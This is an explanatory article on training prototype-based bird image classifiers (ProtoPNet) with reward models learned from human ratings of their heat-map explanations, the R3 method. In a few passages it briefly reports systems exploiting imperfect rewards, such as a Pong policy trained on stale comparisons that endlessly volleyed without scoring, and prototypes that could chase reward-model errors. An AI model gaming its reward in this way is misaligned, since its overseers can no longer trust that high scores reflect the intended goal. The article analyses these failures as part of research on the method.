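# Reinforcement learning from human feedback beyond language models: training on human ratings of explanations

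## What does it mean to train a model on human ratings of its explanations?

Most image classifiers today are neural networks that label a photograph without showing which parts of it led to the label. A smaller family of networks is built to show this. Given a picture of a sparrow, such a network returns the name of the species and heat maps that are warm where part of the picture matched an example stored in training. Ideally the warm area covers the head or a wing, but quite often it covers a branch or the water behind the bird.

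People don't need to know about birds to see that a heat map is wrong when it highlights the background. Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2024) built a training method on that fact in *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*. They had people rate heat maps laid over bird photographs from 1 to 5, trained a second network to predict those ratings, and used its scores to change the classifier itself. Heat maps on the background get low ratings, so the classifier ends up relying less on the background. They call the method R3, after its steps of reward reweighing, reselection and retraining.

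R3 follows the general plan of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), best known for making chatbots give answers people prefer. Li and colleagues keep the human judgements and the learned score, but they replace the rest with something simpler and don't run a reinforcement learning algorithm in the formal sense.

### Judgements, a reward model, an update

Some goals are much easier to recognise than to write down. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, ordinarily needs a reward function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Nobody has a good formula for these tasks, and a rough one tends to produce behaviour that scores well without achieving the intended goal. Having a person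 score every action is impractical because a training run involves hundreds or thousands of hours of behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues asked people to judge a small sample and trained a network to predict the remaining judgments. RLHF therefore has three stages. First, people compare pairs of items and pick the better one in each. Next, a network called the reward model learns from those choices to score any item, including ones nobody has judged. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the policy (the reinforcement learning term for the system in training) so that its outputs score higher. Christiano and colleagues ran all three stages at once, so the policy kept producing new behaviour, raters judged a sample of it, and their answers kept refining the reward model.

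The link between a choice and a number is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model gives item A the score r_A and item B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

where exp(x) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Say A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the formula puts the chance that a person prefers A at 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. During training the reward model pays a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made. If the rater picks A in this example, the penalty is 0.31. If the rater picks B, it is 1.31, and the correction pushes A's score down and B's up.

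Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting the result of a game. The formula also implies that raters stop making mistakes when the gap is large enough. People still make them, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time.

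Christiano and colleagues found that people were far more consistent when they compared two things than when they scored one. On the simulated robots, a reward model trained on comparisons also worked much better than one trained on scores. R3 partly returns to scoring. Its raters give scores under a written rubric, and the comparisons are derived from those scores.

The 2017 experiments used simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. The raters, mostly contractors with a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds to compare each pair. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward function. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, the results were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the human-trained policy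 beat the ordinary one because raters gave credit for any progress towards passing another car, but in Qbert it never cleared the first level. Each human-feedback result comes from a single run, so the details are somewhat uncertain. Probably the most persuasive demonstration had no true reward to compare against. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

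In a 2017 experiment, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the human comparisons at the start of training, and the policy drifted into behaviour that the comparisons didn't cover. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played the same volley endlessly. The researchers concluded that people have to keep judging as the system changes. Li and colleagues train their reward model once, beforehand, and count this as a gain in efficiency. It may well be one, since R3 changes far less than an Atari policy does over a full run, but the 2017 result is a reason to check whether R3 drifts too.

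RLHF predates its use on language models. Li and colleagues date the wave of interest in it to InstructGPT, a 2022 language model, and with language models, people judge pieces of text.

### How a ProtoPNet classifies a bird

R3 repairs a classifier called the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) designed it in *This Looks Like That* to classify images roughly the way a birdwatcher would describe identifying a clay-colored sparrow, by noting that its head and wing look like those of a typical one. They tested it mainly on CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.

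The network takes in a photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels. Convolutional layers, which are standard in image recognition, reduce it to a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version, that encodes what is in and around that part of the picture. These 49 lists are called patches. The network also stores ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all. A prototype is a list of numbers of the same length as a patch, so the two can be compared directly.

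For each prototype the network then computes the squared distance to every patch; *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes this as a window sliding over the grid. If d² is the squared distance between a patch and a prototype, the similarity is

similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

with ε a very small number that prevents division by zero. A perfect match makes the fraction enormous and the similarity large. For a distant patch the fraction approaches 1 and the similarity approaches 0. (Li and colleagues' paper prints a product here where Chen and colleagues have the quotient. It must be a misprint: a product would grow with distance, and their next sentence describes the function as shrinking with it.)

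The 49 similarities for one prototype make up its activation map, which is enlarged to the size of the photograph to make the heat map that people see. For the decision, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 values, a step called max pooling. This gives each prototype a single score for how strongly its part appears anywhere in the picture. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against the head prototype of its own species and 1.447 against the head prototype of a Brewer's sparrow. If ε is ignored, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

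The last layer is linear and computes a weighted sum of the prototype scores for each species, with a separate weight for each prototype. The model predicts the species with the highest total. At the start of training, the weight is 1 for a species' own ten prototypes and −0.5 for all the others, so a match with a cardinal's crest raises the total for "cardinal" and lowers it for every other species. For a red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues report a score of 6.499 on the head prototype and 4.392 on the wing. With weights of 1, these two scores would add 10.891 to that species' total.

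Training alternates between three operations. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together while the linear layer stays fixed. The second, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from any training photograph of the same species. Each prototype is then the encoding of one patch in one photograph, which the network's users can look at. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, projection cannot overturn a prediction made with a sufficient margin if the prototypes move little enough. The third operation tunes the linear layer and pushes the −0.5 weights towards zero, which discourages reasoning such as "it must be a gull, since it is not a cardinal".

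ProtoPNet loses little accuracy compared with a plain classifier built on the same network. Across six underlying networks, it scored at most 3.5 percentage points lower, and on two of them it scored higher.

A ProtoPNet's explanations are useful for human feedback because they are part of the computation. The same prototype produces both the heat map and the score, so moving it changes both. With an ordinary classifier, researchers can compute a saliency map afterward, showing which pixels seem to have influenced the answer, but redrawing the map because people dislike it would leave the classifier unchanged.

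### How prototypes go wrong

The network learns from labels for whole images, so nothing in the training procedure tells it where in the picture the bird is. The first stage of training adds two terms to the ordinary penalty for wrong answers. The cluster cost falls when every photograph has some patch close to a prototype of its own species, and the separation cost falls when patches are far from the prototypes of other species. A patch of open water can help keep all three terms low if the training photographs of one species mostly show it on water and those of the others mostly do not.

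Chen and colleagues noticed that when a prototype lands on the background, its nearest patches usually come from a mixture of species, and they used this to prune such prototypes automatically. The test makes sense for sky or foliage, which appears behind many species. It seems much less suited to the water behind one species of duck, because the nearest patches would all come from the right species. The water is the more harmful case because it is a spurious feature. It occurs with the right answer in the training data but isn't part of the bird, so it would be missing from a photograph of the same duck on a lawn.

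In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), two of the ten prototypes for the red-breasted merganser show background, as do three for the class "snowmobile" in a more general set of photographs. The paper rightly notes that background can supply some context for recognising a class. Snow is decent evidence for a snowmobile but poor evidence for its make, and telling 200 kinds of bird apart is closer to identifying the make.

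Prototypes can also duplicate one another. Five of the ten for the western grebe show its neck. Each species gets ten prototypes, a number fixed in advance, whether or not it has ten distinctive parts. The separation cost only acts between species, so nothing keeps two prototypes of the same species apart. Since the linear layer adds up all the scores, a grebe's neck can count five times.

Inconsistent prototypes are harder to spot, because any single heat map may look fine even though the prototype matches the head in one photograph and the wing in the next. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) defines them as prototypes whose most strongly matching patches fall into at least two separate sets. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) measured how common the problem is using CUB-200-2011, which marks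 the positions of 15 body parts in each photograph. For each prototype, they drew a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the hottest point of the heat map in every test photograph of its species and noted which parts fell inside. They counted a prototype as consistent if the same part was in the box at least 80% of the time. Between 15.1% and 31.6% of ProtoPNet's prototypes passed, depending on which of five underlying networks it used. The failures probably include prototypes that match the background as well as inconsistent ones, but either way most prototypes do not stand for a body part.

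Huang and colleagues trace part of this to the training objective. A prototype for a chipping sparrow's wing is supposed to match that wing and stay far from a field sparrow's, but the two wings are nearly identical, so there may be no set of numbers that does both. The researchers also found that species with a higher share of consistent prototypes had higher accuracy. This is a correlation, but it gives some reason to hope that prototypes can improve without making predictions worse.

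These problems are still open. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers on classifiers of this type and lists the quality and number of prototypes first among the difficulties. It counts R3 among the remedies for background prototypes, but notes that R3 requires prototypes with one clear meaning. A person can hardly give a single rating to a prototype that represents a head in one image and a wing in another.

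Even for a good prototype, the heat map shows where the match is but not whether colour, shape or texture produced it, as Elhadri and colleagues point out. The location may also be wrong. Stretching a 7 by 7 grid over a photograph assumes that each cell still corresponds to its own part of the picture after dozens of layers of processing. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, rejected the technique for their own tests partly for that reason. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, could disrupt the matches with specially crafted noise, or with just the artefacts of JPEG compression.

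### Convincing and accurate

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and it is easy to confuse with whether the explanation is true of the model. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes explicit that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is true of the model and whether or not the model's answer was right.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's answer. Researchers cannot directly observe that process in a form they can compare with the explanation, so they rely on indirect tests, which can give conflicting results, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes.

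Both definitions come from work on language models, but they also apply to pictures. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) also argues that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. This is important for R3 because it means that ratings measure plausibility, whatever raters are asked. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the system made the prediction. They suggest that this may be worse than any other combination of plausibility and faithfulness.

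Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as other claims. Chen and colleagues argue roughly that ProtoPNet is exempt because its heat maps come from the computation that produces the label. The trouble with stretched heat maps suggests that Jacovi and Goldberg are right.

In ordinary RLHF, people rate the output they want more of, such as an answer or a robot's movement. In R3, they rate the model's explanation instead. The rater sees a heatmap over a picture of a bird but isn't told which species the classifier named. A heatmap that neatly highlights the head therefore gets a high rating even when the classifier has mistaken a Brewer's sparrow for a clay-colored sparrow, and one that highlights the water gets a low rating even when the classifier is correct.

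## How do ratings of explanations become a reward model?

### The rubric and the raters

R3's raters score heat maps by a rubric that Li and colleagues wrote. The score depends mainly on how much of the highlighted region lies on the bird:

| Score | Share of the highlighted region on the bird |
|---|---|
| 5 | more than 80% |
| 4 | 50% to 80% |
| 3 | 20% to 50% |
| 2 | some, but less than 20% |
| 1 | none |

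In the final version of the paper, raters may then add or subtract a point depending on how meaningful or characteristic the highlighted body part is. If about 60% of the highlighted region is on the bird, the base score is 4. A rater might raise it to 5 if the region covers a distinctive head, or lower it to 3 if it covers plain belly feathers.

Raters mostly measure by eye. Before the adjustment, a small spot on the bill and a large blob over the whole body both get a 5, even if the rater finds the small spot far more informative. Li and colleagues made the rubric this strict deliberately. They accept that scores on a scale can vary between raters, and they argue that a clear rule reduces the variation. The adjustment probably brings some of it back, since raters will disagree about which body parts are characteristic and some know more about birds than others.

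Li and colleagues also considered asking people to compare two prototypes, or to call a prototype good or bad. They report the most success with the scale but give no figures for the alternatives, so it's hard to tell how much the choice mattered. Their result goes against the finding of Christiano and colleagues that people are more consistent when they compare. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual explanation that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1, but can confidently pick the better of two. The rubric avoids much of this difficulty by defining in advance what a 3 or a 4 means.

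A scale also yields more data for the same effort. When a person compares two heat maps, researchers learn only which of the two is better, but they can compare a single rating with every other rating they have. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), which studies how to score items from human judgements, also lists a smaller volume of data as a drawback of comparisons. It recommends collecting both ratings and comparisons, and identifies a simple setting in which a mixture gives more accurate scores than either alone for the same budget. R3 uses only ratings and turns them into comparisons afterwards.

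In the first version of the paper, from July 2023, Li and colleagues rated the heat maps themselves. From the second version on, they hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and averaged six workers' scores for each heat map. This was clearly better, because the designers of a method know which heat maps they want it to produce, and a reward model trained on their ratings may learn that preference along with the rubric. Hired workers have less of a stake in the result, and averaging six scores reduces the effect of any one worker's mistakes.

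The raters judge one heat map at a time, which limits what the reward model can learn. They can mark down a heat map that spreads over the head and the wing of the same bird, but they can't notice an inconsistent prototype, because the inconsistency only shows across several photographs. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future raters could judge several heat maps together.

### From 700 ratings to 49,000 comparisons

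A single ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes can produce some 12 million heat maps from about 30 training photographs for each of 200 species. Li and colleagues collected ratings for 700 of these heat maps from six workers each, or 4,200 ratings in all. According to the slides that accompany their paper, *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations via Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, they took the heat maps from a ProtoPNet that had already gone through its ordinary training. They trained the reward model on 500 of the 700, chosen at random, and tested it on the other 200.

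Next they paired the rated heat maps and recorded which one in each pair had the higher average rating. For example, suppose the six workers gave heat map A scores of 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 4, for an average of 4.5, and heat map B averaged 4.0. The pair would be recorded as "A is better than B". This discards the size of the gap, so 4.5 against 4.0 counts the same as 5 against 1.

Li and colleagues discard any pair whose average ratings are less than 0.5 apart, to increase the contrast. With six raters, a gap of 0.5 means a total difference of three points. If a third heat map C averages 4.17, the filter removes both the pair of A and C and the pair of C and B. This removes the comparisons whose order is most likely to be an accident of who did the rating. It also removes the examples that would teach the reward model to tell a good heat map from a slightly better one. *From Approximation to Emergence*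 describes the same problem for language models, where the reward model may learn crude distinctions and miss subtle ones if every rejected answer is obviously bad.

Li and colleagues say that pairing heat maps "combinatorially increases the amount of preference data", and that this lets them train a good reward model on few ratings. A set of 500 heat maps has 124,750 possible pairs, and the second version of the paper reports 49,125 training comparisons. The 200 test heat maps have 19,900 possible pairs, and that version reports 13,831 test comparisons. The final version rounds the comparison counts to 49,000 and 14,000.

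The amount of evidence grows much more slowly than the number of comparisons, because all 49,125 comparisons can be worked out from the 500 ratings without asking people anything more. Many comparisons also follow from others, since if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C. Each training heat map appears in 197 comparisons on average, so if the six workers misjudge one, the mistake affects many comparisons. If raters had judged 49,125 separate pairs of heat maps, such mistakes would largely cancel out.

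Pairing every rating with every other still makes sense, because the Bradley-Terry loss needs pairs. Splitting the 500 heat maps into 250 pairs would use each rating only once and waste most of the information about how it compares with the others. The danger of using every pair is overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples and does poorly on new ones.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, the developers of InstructGPT had people rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt in 2022, which gives between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt. The reward model overfitted when they shuffled these comparisons into the training data as if they were unrelated, so they averaged all the comparisons for one prompt into a single update.

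R3's ratings form one group of 500 instead of many small groups, and Li and colleagues describe no comparable correction. They train for five passes over the data, so the network processes each heat map roughly 980 times. The 200 held-out heat maps therefore matter, because a network that had only memorised the other 500 would do badly on them.

The two heat maps in an R3 pair usually come from different photographs, often of different species, whereas language model raters normally compare two answers to the same question. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require a shared question. People have long applied the formula to players who meet in random pairings. The paper also proves that, on average, two answers to different prompts differ more in quality than two answers to the same prompt, so comparisons across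 prompts tend to be clearer.

R3's raters never have to compare unlike items directly, because the rubric puts every heat map on the same scale. Pairing heat maps from different photographs produces larger gaps in ratings, which probably help training. The larger gaps probably also make the test easier than it would be if both heat maps in each pair came from the same photograph.

### The network and its loss

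The reward model has to estimate how much of the highlighted region lies on the bird, so it needs both the heat map, which shows the highlight, and the photograph, which shows the bird. Li and colleagues give it a separate branch for each input. Each branch is a ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers, followed by two more convolutional layers. The network joins the two outputs, and a final linear layer turns them into a single number. A sigmoid function then maps that number to a value between 0 and 1. A reward near 1 should mean that people would rate the heat map highly.

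Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula. Write r for the reward of the first heat map in a pair and r′ for the reward of the second. The penalty for that pair is

−log( e^r / (e^r + e^r′) ) if the first heat map has the higher rating,

−log( e^r′ / (e^r + e^r′) ) if the second one has,

and the loss is the sum of these penalties over all the pairs. The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability that the model gives to the order the raters produced.

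The sigmoid puts a ceiling on this probability. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible gap is 1, and the formula then gives

e / (1 + e) ≈ 0.73.

The reward model can't put the chance that people prefer the better of two heat maps above 73%, however obvious the comparison. That chance should be close to 100% when one heat map is squarely on a bird's head and the other is on open water. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps their model's probability at 95%. A cap of 73% would correspond to assuming random answers 54% of the time.

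The reward model is therefore not calibrated, meaning its probabilities don't match how often people prefer one heat map to the other. This doesn't affect its ranking, where a reward of 0.8 is still above a reward of 0.3, and R3 never uses the probabilities.

The distances between rewards are less reliable, because the limited range can compress them. Suppose four heat maps have ratings of 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the network could assign them any rewards between 0 and 1. Evenly spaced rewards of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1 give a total penalty of 2.76 over the six pairs. Giving both poor heat maps a 0 and both good ones a 1 gives the lowest possible total, 2.64.

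In this small example, training to the end would erase the difference between a 4 and a 5, because widening the gap between good and bad heat maps reduces the loss more than separating the two good ones. Li and colleagues stop after five passes, and the trained model doesn't go nearly that far, since its average rewards on bird photographs are in the middle of the range. But the loss still pushes the model in that direction, so a gap of 0.1 near the top of the scale may not mean the same as one in the middle.

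*From Approximation to Emergence* warns against treating a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of quality, and recommends checking its ranking accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration, and the behaviour that results from training on it. Li and colleagues check all of these except calibration. The warning applies to R3 because its later steps compare average rewards with fixed cut-offs, so the rewards' values matter as well as their order. When Li and colleagues trained a second reward model for photographs of cars, its rewards were higher overall than the bird model's. They attribute this to the new reward model, so a reward of 0.7 for a car isn't comparable with a reward of 0.7 for a bird.

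### How well the model ranks

Li and colleagues tested how many ratings the method needs by training reward models on smaller sets and measuring how often each model put a test pair in the right order. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Ratings used for training | Individual judgements | Possible pairs | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 4,950 | 69.5% |
| 200 | 1,200 | 19,900 | 77.3% |
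| 300 | 1,800 | 44,850 | 83.3% |
| 400 | 2,400 | 79,800 | 88.7% |
| 500 | 3,000 | 124,750 | 90.1% |

The second and third columns are calculated from the first, at six judgements per rating, and include the close pairs that Li and colleagues later discard. Each of the earlier hundreds of ratings adds 5 to 8 percentage points to the reward model's accuracy, but the last hundred adds only 1.4, so the curve may be flattening. The classifier starts to benefit at around 300 ratings, when the reward model still gets one pair in six wrong.

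The network takes in a photograph and a heat map and matches human ratings nine times out of ten, so it has learned something about what the raters were looking for. Three thousand short judgements is a small amount of labour for this result. The rubric helps a lot, because overlap with a bird is fairly easy for an image network to detect.

The 90% accuracy applies only to pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5. Based on the reported counts, about 30% of the possible test pairs were too close to include. If the reward model did no better than guessing on those, its accuracy over all pairs would be about 78%. This calculation is harsh because some of the excluded pairs are exact ties with no right answer, but closely rated pairs are common in practice.

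Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 90.09% ± 0.20. The range probably shows how much results vary when they repeat the training, as such ranges do elsewhere in the paper. It doesn't include the uncertainty from testing on only 200 heat maps. That uncertainty would be about a quarter of a percentage point if the 13,831 test comparisons were independent, and about 2 points with 200 independent observations. The second figure is probably closer, since every comparison comes from the same 200 heat maps. Even an error of 2 points leaves little doubt that the model ranks well, but the gain from 400 to 500 ratings is less certain.

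The first two versions of the paper both report exactly 13,831 test comparisons, although the raters and the rule for excluding pairs changed between them. New ratings and a new rule should have left a different number of pairs, and Li and colleagues don't explain the match.

It also seems odd that about 39% of the possible training pairs survived the exclusion, against 70% of the possible test pairs. Li and colleagues split the heat maps at random, so the two shares should be within a few points of each other if the same rule applied to both. They may have used only some of the eligible training pairs, or they may have kept the test comparisons, or just their number, from the first version. If they kept the comparisons themselves, the 90% would measure how well a model trained on the workers' ratings agrees with the researchers' own, which would be a different result, though still a respectable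 one.

The test is also narrow, because the 500 training heat maps and the 200 test heat maps all show birds from one dataset and come from a ProtoPNet that R3 had not yet changed. Once the update begins, the reward model has to score heat maps from prototypes that R3 has moved or replaced, and nobody has rated those heat maps.

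## How does the reward change the image classifier?

R3 uses the trained reward model's heat map scores to change the classifier in three steps. Reweighing shifts a mediocre prototype towards the places where its heat maps score best. Reselection replaces a bad prototype with a new one. Retraining then repeats the ordinary ProtoPNet training so that the rest of the network can adapt. Li and colleagues call reweighing and reselection together the R2 step.

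R3 replaces, reweighs or keeps each prototype depending on its mean reward. It computes the prototype's heat map on each of the roughly 30 training photographs of its species and averages the rewards. Li and colleagues set separate cut-offs for each network. For a ProtoPNet built on VGG-19, a standard image network, with ten prototypes per species, R3 replaces prototypes with a mean reward below 0.25, reweighs those with a mean of at least 0.25 but below 0.40, and leaves the rest alone. A replacement must have a mean reward above 0.43.

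The overview diagram in Li and colleagues' published paper includes heat maps with rewards of 0.90, 0.13 and 0.78. If these were averages over a whole species, R3 would discard the prototype with 0.13 and keep the other two unchanged.

A prototype's mean reward can hide a serious fault. Suppose a prototype matches the bird's head in half the photographs, with a reward of 0.8 each time, and open water in the other half, with a reward of 0.1. Its mean reward is 0.45, so R3 does nothing to it, although half of its explanations are wrong.

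### Reweighing

For each training photograph of the species, R3 finds the patch nearest to the prototype. Write d² for the squared distance to that patch and r for the reward of the prototype's heat map on that photograph. R3 then moves the prototype to maximise

sum over the photographs of r / (100 d² + 1).

A photograph contributes its full reward when the prototype coincides with the nearest patch, and less as the distance grows. Only the prototype moves in this step, so the total rises as it gets closer to the patches, especially those with high rewards.

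In an example with only two photographs of a species, the prototype's heat map gets a reward of 0.8 on photograph A, where it covers the head, and 0.2 on photograph B, where it mostly covers a branch. The prototype starts closer to B's branch patch, at a squared distance of 0.002, than to A's head patch, at 0.01. The total is 0.8/2 + 0.2/1.2, or 0.567. Moving the prototype until both squared distances are 0.005 raises the total to 1.0/1.5, or 0.667. The table adds the two extreme positions, for patches a squared distance of 0.02 apart.

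| Position of the prototype | Squared distance to A (head) | Squared distance to B (branch) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.567 |
| Halfway | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.667 |
| On the head patch | 0 | 0.02 | 0.867 |
| On the branch patch | 0.02 | 0 | 0.467 |

The best position is almost exactly on the head patch. Even at the start, where the branch is closer, a small step towards the head adds about three times as much to photograph A's part of the total as it takes away from photograph B's. (These figures hold the two rewards fixed while the prototype moves.)

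The factor of 100 is there because the nearest patches are usually very close to the prototype. Without it, the same move from the start to the halfway position would raise the total only from 0.992 to 0.995, leaving almost nothing to optimise. Li and colleagues report that 100 worked best.

The factor also means that, during reweighing, a distant patch hardly affects where the prototype moves, even if its reward is high. In the sparrow example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow was at a squared distance of about 0.31 from the head prototype of a Brewer's sparrow. At that distance, a patch with a reward of 0.8 adds only 0.025 to the total, and a small step towards the patch raises this contribution less than 1/40 as much as the same step would at a squared distance of 0.01.

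Prototypes that lie on the background in every photograph are the hardest to improve. Suppose a merganser prototype highlights water in all 30 photographs and gets a reward of 0.1 each time. Every denominator in the sum is at least 1, so the total can't exceed the sum of the rewards, which is 3. A prototype with a mean reward of 0.35 over the same 30 photographs could reach 10.5. Li and colleagues say this limit leaves background prototypes with "minimal room for change".

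The ceiling is only part of the explanation. If every reward is ten times smaller, the total is ten times smaller everywhere, but its peak stays in the same place. Low rewards can slow the prototype down because the slope is gentler, but they don't change where it ends up. The bigger obstacle is that the total includes only the patch nearest the prototype in each photograph. For the water prototype, all 30 of those patches show water. The duck's head is somewhere among the 48 other patches in each photograph, which don't count. If the 30 rewards are also about equal, maximising the total moves the prototype towards the most typical patch of water.

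Reweighing should therefore work best on prototypes with mixed results. If a prototype matches the bird in some photographs and a branch in others, the rewards differ and the good patches are already in the sum. Li and colleagues' observations agree with this. Reweighing left prototypes of quality 1 on the raters' scale unchanged and was more likely to improve those of quality 2 or higher.

Li and colleagues don't say whether the rewards act as fixed weights when reweighing updates a prototype. The reward depends on the heat map, which depends on the prototype, so moving a prototype also changes its reward. Li and colleagues write that getting closer to high-reward patches is "the only way to maximize this objective", which is true if the rewards are fixed during the update.

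If the update also followed the gradient of the reward model, the prototype could raise the total by producing any heat map the reward model scores highly. That heat map might lie on the bird, or it might score highly only because of a mistake in the reward model. Fixed weights avoid most of this risk, because the reward model then only sets how much each patch counts. Fixed weights also fit better with the paper's explanation of why background prototypes barely move, since a gradient through the reward model could in principle move a prototype off the water.

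### Reselection

To reselect a prototype, R3 picks a random patch from a random training photograph of the species and temporarily puts it in the prototype's place. It then computes the candidate's heat maps on the species' photographs and averages their rewards. If the average is above the acceptance threshold and no other prototype already uses the patch, the patch becomes the new prototype. Otherwise R3 draws another patch in the same way.

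Li and colleagues modelled reselection on ProtoPNet's projection step. Both move a prototype to a real image patch that people can look at, but projection chooses the nearest patch, while reselection chooses by reward, regardless of distance. This lets a prototype jump from the water to the duck's head in one step.

Chen and colleagues pruned background prototypes. Li and colleagues prefer to replace them because each species then keeps all ten of its prototypes, and an extra prototype on a useful part of the bird may help identify the bird.

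Li and colleagues found that random selection took less computation and gave more diverse prototypes than scoring every patch and taking the one with the highest reward. Thirty photographs with 49 patches each give 1,470 candidates per species, and scoring each candidate on 30 photographs takes about 44,000 reward calculations. If one patch in ten were good enough, random selection would find one after ten tries on average, or about 300 calculations.

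Diversity probably matters more. If the reward model scores heads slightly above wings and tails, the highest-scoring patches of a species will mostly show heads, and taking the best ones would give several prototypes for the same head. The ban on reusing a patch would not prevent this, because the same head also appears in neighbouring patches and other photographs. Random drawing accepts any patch above the threshold, so it can also select wings and tails.

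Another argument for random drawing, which Li and colleagues don't make, is that it should select fewer of the reward model's mistakes. When the model gives a patch far too high a score, that patch is likely to be at the top of the list. Searching all 1,470 candidates for the maximum would tend to find such patches, while a random draw that stops at the first acceptable patch will only sometimes select one.

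R3 also reselects any prototype that shares its patch with another prototype of the same species, regardless of reward. This removes exact duplicates but not near ones. The western grebe whose five neck prototypes each come from a different patch would keep all five if their rewards were high enough. In the second version of the paper, Li and colleagues acknowledge that several high-reward prototypes still end up on the same part of the bird.

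### How many prototypes change

In the final version of the paper, R3 reselects 384 of the 2,000 prototypes in the VGG-19 network with ten prototypes per species, and reweighs 644. Together, these are about half of the prototypes. The table gives the counts Li and colleagues report for all six networks and the combined shares calculated from them. The last column gives the combined share from the second version of the paper.

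| Network (prototypes per species) | Reselected | Reweighed | Changed, final version | Changed, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 (5) | 107 of 1,000 | 432 of 1,000 | 54% | 25% |
| VGG-19 (10) | 384 of 2,000 | 644 of 2,000 | 51% | 24% |
| ResNet-34 (10) | 349 of 2,000 | 702 of 2,000 | 53% | 25% |
| ResNet-50 (10) | 365 of 2,000 | 749 of 2,000 | 56% | 26% |
| DenseNet-121 (10) | 294 of 2,000 | 662 of 2,000 | 48% | 28% |
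| DenseNet-161 (10) | 276 of 2,000 | 598 of 2,000 | 44% | 26% |

The combined shares assume that no prototype is both reweighed and reselected, but the sources are slightly inconsistent about this. The paper's algorithm puts reweighing before reselection, so R3 might reweigh a prototype and then discard it. The results tables list reselection first. According to Li and colleagues' slides, the reward threshold determines which treatment a prototype gets.

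The slides are probably right. In the second version of the paper, Li and colleagues put the share of updated prototypes below 28%, which is roughly the largest share you get by adding the two counts. The thresholds are also consistent with this, because in all six networks in that version the acceptance threshold is above the reweighing threshold, so a prototype that has just been replaced scores too high to be reweighed.

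The share of changed prototypes roughly doubled between the two versions, and it isn't clear why. Because the thresholds are fixed, a new reward model that scored heat maps slightly lower overall would put many more prototypes below them, even if it ranked the heat maps in the same order.

Li and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at how the rewards were distributed in each network and whether the low ones clustered around particular values. A reweighing threshold of 0.35 or 0.40 worked for every network, but the other two thresholds needed more tuning. In the second version, the reselection threshold ranges from 0.18 for ResNet-50 to 0.35 for VGG-19 with five prototypes per species, and the acceptance threshold from 0.40 to 0.50. R3 therefore depends on three hand-set numbers for each network as well as on the human ratings, and anyone who applies it to new images or trains a new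 reward model will probably have to set the thresholds again.

### Retraining

After the R2 step, the prototypes are in better places, but the rest of the network is still adapted to the old ones. If R3 has replaced a merganser prototype that showed water with a patch from the bird's head, the linear layer still multiplies the new prototype's score by the weight it learned for water. The convolutional layers have also not been trained to distinguish this patch from the heads of other ducks.

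The rewards don't prevent prototypes from matching other species, because neither reweighing nor reselection checks for this. A patch of plain brown wing could pass the acceptance test and still fit dozens of sparrow species. Li and colleagues found that the R2 step alone made the classifier considerably less accurate.

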